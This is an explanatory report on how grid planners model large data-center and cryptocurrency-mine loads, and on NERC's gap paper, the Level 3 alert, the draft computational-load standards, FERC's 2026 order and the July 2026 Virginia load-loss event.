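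### Two kinds of simulation

Planners mostly use positive-sequence models, also called phasor models. These treat the grid's three phases as balanced and track the size and timing of the alternating wave without calculating its full shape. This simplification makes it practical to simulate an entire interconnection, and the models work well for slow regional swings and changes in frequency.

Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models calculate the actual waveforms in very small time steps and can include the fast controls inside power electronics. They need far more data and computing time, so most utilities use them only for selected areas. The gap paper recommends EMT models for studying forced oscillations above 5 Hz, and Yazdanpanah reported that positive-sequence simulations cannot capture oscillations like the 23 Hz one in Texas.

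A model that treats the phases as balanced can also miss the cause of a disconnection. At the four Texas cryptocurrency mines in April 2024, for example, voltage on the faulted phase had probably fallen well below the three-phase average. Schneider's traditional UPS responds to a dip on any single phase, so a model that uses only the average could show a site staying connected when the real site would switch to battery.

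### Why existing load models fall short

The standard way to represent demand in these studies is the composite load model, which has about 130 parameters. Engineers developed it mainly to represent motors, especially those in home air conditioners, which can slow voltage recovery after a fault. Its electronic component is simple because it originally represented televisions and personal computers. According to the gap paper, this component cannot reproduce the controls of an industrial UPS.

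Some researchers have instead adapted an electric-vehicle charger model that the Electric Power Research Institute developed in 2022. The model represents disconnection and reconnection more flexibly, but its logic is based on chargers, which may behave differently from a UPS. It cannot reproduce the repeated swings in demand from AI training or the behavior of batteries and generators on the same site. It was also available as a standard component in only one simulation program.

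A newer model, Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing (PERC1), appeared after the working group had drafted most of its analysis. The gap paper mentions it only in footnotes, as the most advanced model for large electronic loads and one that may narrow some of the gaps. It represents when a load stops drawing power and how it comes back. Workshop slides from ERCOT (2026) link to the model and show how planners can divide a site into two parts, for example 30% cooling and 70% electronic load, and model each separately.

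The gap paper does not report any test of PERC1 against a recorded disturbance at a data center. Schneider presented a comparison of a UPS model with laboratory results at NERC's conference, but it covered one manufacturer's equipment, not a whole site. Schneider also showed that the rate at which load returns depends on a setting, which is typically 10% of the load per second but can range from 0.33% to 100%. A full return could take anywhere from one second to five minutes, so even a well-designed model would give wrong results if this setting were wrong.

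### The ITIC curve as a substitute

Without site-specific data, planners often assume that a data center follows the ITIC curve. The gap paper warns that the curve describes computer power supplies and may not apply when a UPS separates them from the grid.

The curve requires equipment to keep running through dips of 20 milliseconds to half a second only if voltage stays at or above 70% of normal. The dips in the Virginia event were much deeper, so a model based on the curve would have allowed the load to disconnect at the first dip rather than at the third, when the dip-counting controls acted. The curve also does not specify when load returns.

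Even so, ERCOT applied the curve to more than 15 GW of large electronic loads in its 2025 studies, according to Grid Monitor. ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025) calls for studies that include the loss of the proposed load, and for cautious trip settings at other electronic loads unless their owners can justify better ones. This is a sensible precaution against high frequency, but it is less clearly cautious for low voltage, where a load that stays connected can make conditions worse.

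### Missing settings and measurements

No single generic model is likely to fit every site. ERCOT (2024) found that similar voltage dips caused very different load reductions at different cryptocurrency mines. Even two identical UPS units can respond differently to a dip if one runs in "eco mode", which saves energy by letting power bypass the converters while grid voltage is good.

Utilities often do not know these details, and their engineers may not know what equipment is inside a data center. When the working group wrote the gap paper, no NERC standard specifically required data-center owners to submit models, and some owners considered the information too sensitive to share. Owners also may not know what a grid study needs, and equipment manufacturers protect their control software as intellectual property.

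High-speed recordings could reveal some of this, but NERC's standards require recorders at certain generators and transmission sites, not at large loads. Dominion has installed its own meters at the connections of 51 data centers. Data centers are also harder to test than power plants, where engineers can deliberately disturb the controls and measure the response. At a data center, they generally have to wait for a real fault, and the most common faults may be too mild to trigger every control.

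Planning studies also miss risks because of the scenarios they test. The ordinary test events in NERC's main transmission planning standard, TPL-001, do not explicitly include the loss of several large loads at once. The standard requires dynamic load models only in near-term studies of peak demand. But a data center that runs all night can have a larger effect when other demand is low and fewer generators are running.

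More detailed models would still miss some problems. The gap paper notes that even the best EMT models leave out some control details, and that engineers have discovered many interactions between power electronics only after they occurred on the grid. Some of these interactions arise from a wrong setting, a faulty device or a change made after the study, so a model of the site as designed would not show them.

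## How were the papers received, and what followed?

### Why NERC's rules did not reach data centers

Most large loads are not registered entities, so NERC's standards do not bind them directly. NERC's gap paper traces many of its other findings to this gap. Transmission owners must set requirements for connecting large customers, and planners must study the effects of each new connection. But the standards do not require a data center to help with the study, supply an accurate model or report later changes to its control software.

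NERC also cannot compel an unregistered data center to answer its requests for information after a disturbance, as it can with registered entities. The working group wrote that this "can impair" the search for root causes. The cautious wording is appropriate, since NERC explained most of the July 2024 loss in Virginia without such powers.

The registry used to include load-serving entities, the companies that supply electricity to end customers, but NERC removed them about ten years ago. The working group suggested bringing that category back, registering the large loads themselves, or both. Newly registered organizations would have to provide demand forecasts and models, follow grid operators' instructions, meet requirements on ride-through and ramp rates, and report security breaches.

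### Who used the papers

In their evidence, Missouri's utility commission staff cited the 2025 white paper's low ranking of harmonics. The gap paper later kept that ranking because engineers have established ways to reduce harmonics and the effects are usually local. However, a state commission also has to consider local effects on neighboring customers, which the ranking does not cover.

Researchers such as Shamseldein and colleagues also drew on the 2025 white paper, but the gap paper influenced policy more directly. NERC (2026) presented its proposed rules for registering data centers as a response to the working group's recommendations. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order directing NERC to write standards, cites NERC's reviews of actual disturbances but neither white paper. The disturbances, rather than the papers, seem to have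 persuaded FERC that the matter was urgent.

### Alerts and a voluntary guideline

NERC can issue an alert much faster than a standard. A Level 2 alert recommends actions, and a Level 3 alert lists actions that NERC considers essential. Registered entities must respond to both, but neither alert has the legal force of a standard.

The Level 2 alert of September 2025 covered how utilities study, connect, commission and operate large loads. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC concluded from the responses that it needed to change its registry and standards, and should issue a Level 3 alert in the meantime.

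NERC's board approved the Level 3 alert and in its resolution cited numerous losses of computational load since 2022 that existing methods had not predicted (NERC, 2026). Registered entities had to acknowledge the alert by May 11, 2026, and report on their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert called for changes to how these entities model, study, monitor, commission, operate and protect computational loads. It also covered utilities that had no such loads but could plausibly receive a request, and NERC advised them to act before one arrived (NERC, 2026).

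The guideline NERC published the same month is voluntary but has a wider audience. It makes recommendations to equipment manufacturers as well as to utilities and grid operators, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The draft guideline received more than 800 comments, according to NERC's action plan (2026). The first draft of the 2025 white paper received about half as many.

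### The first standards for computational loads

In November 2025, NERC expected to file changes to its registry in early 2027 and to draft and file standards during that year. By March 2026 it had moved the registry filing up to the end of 2026. FERC's order of July 16 made that target mandatory because the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". They also required a plan for the next phase of standards by March 1, 2027.

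NERC's first proposal for registration, in April 2026, covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more, according to Climate Solutions Law. After receiving comments, NERC raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts in August. It also split the new category into separate registrations for a site's owner and its operator, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The definition covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines but excludes arc furnaces and hydrogen electrolyzers, even though both white papers count them as large loads.

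NERC (2026) opened the draft standards for comment on the same timetable. Three are new, and each corresponds to weaknesses described in the gap paper:

| Draft standard | Subject | Related weakness in the gap paper |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Connection, studies and modeling data | Owners had no duty to supply models or help with studies |
| CLO-002 | Operating data and communications | Grid operators often could not see what a site was doing, and no protocol governed contact with its staff |
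| CLO-003 | Coordination of protection, and monitoring of disturbances | Utilities and data centers chose their protection settings separately, and no NERC standard required recorders at large loads |

Texas RE says much of the wording comes from standards that already apply to other registered entities. NERC also revised two standards on connections so that a company could not face penalties under both the old and new rules for the same violation.

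The most important omission is a minimum requirement for ride-through. Wharton (2026) explained in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that, in the first phase, utilities would set connection requirements and planners would specify the data they need, including how a site trips, rides through a disturbance and recovers. An owner might have to disclose that its data center disconnects from the grid after three voltage dips, but NERC's standards would not prohibit the disconnection.

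The Large Loads Working Group addressed this omission in a separate draft paper on disturbance performance, which it released for comment on July 30. The draft proposes a minimum capability for riding through voltage dips and restoring consumption afterwards. Regions could set stricter requirements if their own studies justified them. According to Wharton, the minimum should become part of a standard in 2027.

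The first standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, December 2, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

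### The Virginia event of July 22, 2026

Six days after FERC's order, Northern Virginia had the largest sudden transfer of load in PJM's history. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it. In a preliminary explanation presented alongside Wharton's slides, Dominion said that badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment cleared the resulting fault in two to three cycles, or about 33 to 50 milliseconds.

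As in July 2024, the line then reconnected automatically while the fault was still there. Judging by Dominion's log, there were about six faults in 81 seconds, almost the same pattern as two years earlier. The log records a loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33 and another 1,099 MW at 7:57:40.

PJM attributed the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. That is plausible, but Dominion's log also shows two more failed reconnections in the 15 seconds before the second loss, so further voltage dips may have contributed. The sequence is also uncertain because PJM's readings show the full drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second loss. The first loss came after several dips, which is consistent with controls that count dips, but neither company identified such controls as the cause.

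Published figures for the total loss also differ:

- **More than 3,000 MW:** This was the early estimate, used by Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, among others.
- **3,779 MW:** PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.
- **3,869 MW:** Load in Dominion's zone fell from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW.
- **4,069 MW:** This is the sum of the two losses in Dominion's log.

The early estimate was a lower bound, so it is consistent with the later figures. The drops in total load are net changes, so they would understate the loss if some sites returned or other demand rose at the same time. Neither company has explained the 200 MW difference between Dominion's two figures. Both companies' totals support an estimated loss of roughly 3,800 MW, or about 22% of the load in Dominion's zone.

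Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. One nearby generator absorbed 266 megavolt-amperes of reactive power to hold voltage down. Capacitor banks disconnected, and operators switched on reactors, which also lower voltage. Dominion found that one data center had fed current back into the fault. Customers returned their load to the grid within 30 minutes, compared with more than three hours in 2024. PJM reported no significant effects on reliability.

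The event supports the 2025 white paper's ranking of ride-through as a high priority, because a fault that the utility's equipment cleared correctly still removed about two and a half times as much load as the 2024 event. The event also illustrates the gap paper's criticism of the balancing standard BAL-001. PJM's area control error reached 3,928 MW during its largest load transfer ever, but operators corrected it within nine minutes, so PJM stayed within the standard's 30-minute limit.

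The event did not test the most serious warnings, about generators losing synchronism or outages spreading. The Eastern Interconnection is large enough to absorb a sudden loss of load that size. In Texas, the same loss would have exceeded ERCOT's limit.

Grid companies put the responsibility on the data centers. Ed Baine, who runs Dominion's utilities, said the company typically expects them to ride through such faults, according to Baxtel. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said they were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). He compared them to early wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

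### Regional requirements

Texas moved earlier than NERC. In 2024, ERCOT changed its rules to let it require high-speed recorders at loads of 75 MW or more. In November 2025, it proposed ride-through requirements for large electronic loads, which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The proposed requirements cover frequency as well as voltage, and ERCOT planned to verify that sites could comply, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

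The amount of new load planned in Texas helps explain the hurry. ERCOT's slides, which NERC (2026) published after its February conference, list 5,728 MW of large loads operating and another 17,181 MW with approved studies or permission to connect. These figures cover only loads that went through ERCOT's connection process for large loads.

The evidence from Texas comes mostly from cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT's slides list the events since 2023 in which large loads dropped after a fault. Three each involved a single industrial site, one involved a mix of oil, gas and cryptocurrency sites, and the rest involved only cryptocurrency mines. The case for applying the same rule to data centers therefore depends more on Virginia's experience.

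PJM had no equivalent rule when the July 2026 event occurred. In August its staff began considering stronger connection requirements, including ride-through, and PJM made its proposal to FERC in November. The Southwest Power Pool has also been revising how it connects large loads, according to the gap paper. Owens (2026) noted in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that Ireland has experienced similar drops in load and proposed its own rule.

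NERC's first phase would include some sites too small for ERCOT to classify as large loads in Texas, because NERC's threshold is 50 MW and ERCOT's is 75 MW. But NERC's first standards mainly cover what a site's owner must tell the utility, while ERCOT's rule governs how the site operates during a disturbance.

### Objections and responses

**Compliance and enforcement.** In *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm Steptoe warned data-center companies that NERC's April proposal carried the burden of complying with new standards and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC. NERC's higher thresholds spare smaller sites, but the owners of larger ones still face both.

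The higher thresholds may also leave out sites that matter collectively. The data center connections that dropped load in July 2024 lost an average of about 25 MW each, which is half the new threshold and slightly above the original one. Many of those sites might still qualify, because a connection's loss is not the same as its site's full size and NERC's August draft counts all the connections to one site together. However, a large site connected below 100 kilovolts would not have to register.

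FERC's order raises the question of whether federal reliability rules can apply directly to electricity customers. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) described the order as possibly FERC's first effort to consider this for customers connected directly to the bulk power system, and noted that the law gives FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators" of that system. This is a strong basis for regulating data centers on high-voltage lines. It is a weaker basis for regulating sites on local distribution lines, which the law excludes, but the 100-kilovolt threshold avoids many of those disputes.

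Data-center owners are reluctant to share operating data because it could reveal their workloads, efficiency or business practices, according to the gap paper. Cryptocurrency miners have a similar concern about revealing how they respond to electricity prices. The working group acknowledged these concerns but recommended making it mandatory to provide models and forecasts, because planners cannot assess a site's effects without them.

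Some existing UPS models cannot stay connected to the grid through every voltage dip. Newer firmware and the record of the more resilient Virginia sites show that better performance is possible, but they don't show how much it would cost to upgrade the rest.

Cooper (2026) argued in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that firm rules need not slow development, because the first facilities built to the new Texas standard were about to open. Cooper is chief executive of ON.energy, a vendor with a commercial interest in such rules. Developers were willing to build to the standard, but the facilities had not yet gone through a real fault.

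PJM's staff had the opposite concern, that NERC's first standards would not include a ride-through minimum. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, said such requirements need to be in place before a load connects. NERC responded by working in phases and using the Level 3 alert so that "risk mitigation starts right away", as the American Public Power Association reported. FERC accepted the phased approach. But the gap paper notes that a data center can go from concept to operation in one to two years, so some sites designed in 2026 could be running before a ride-through standard takes effect.
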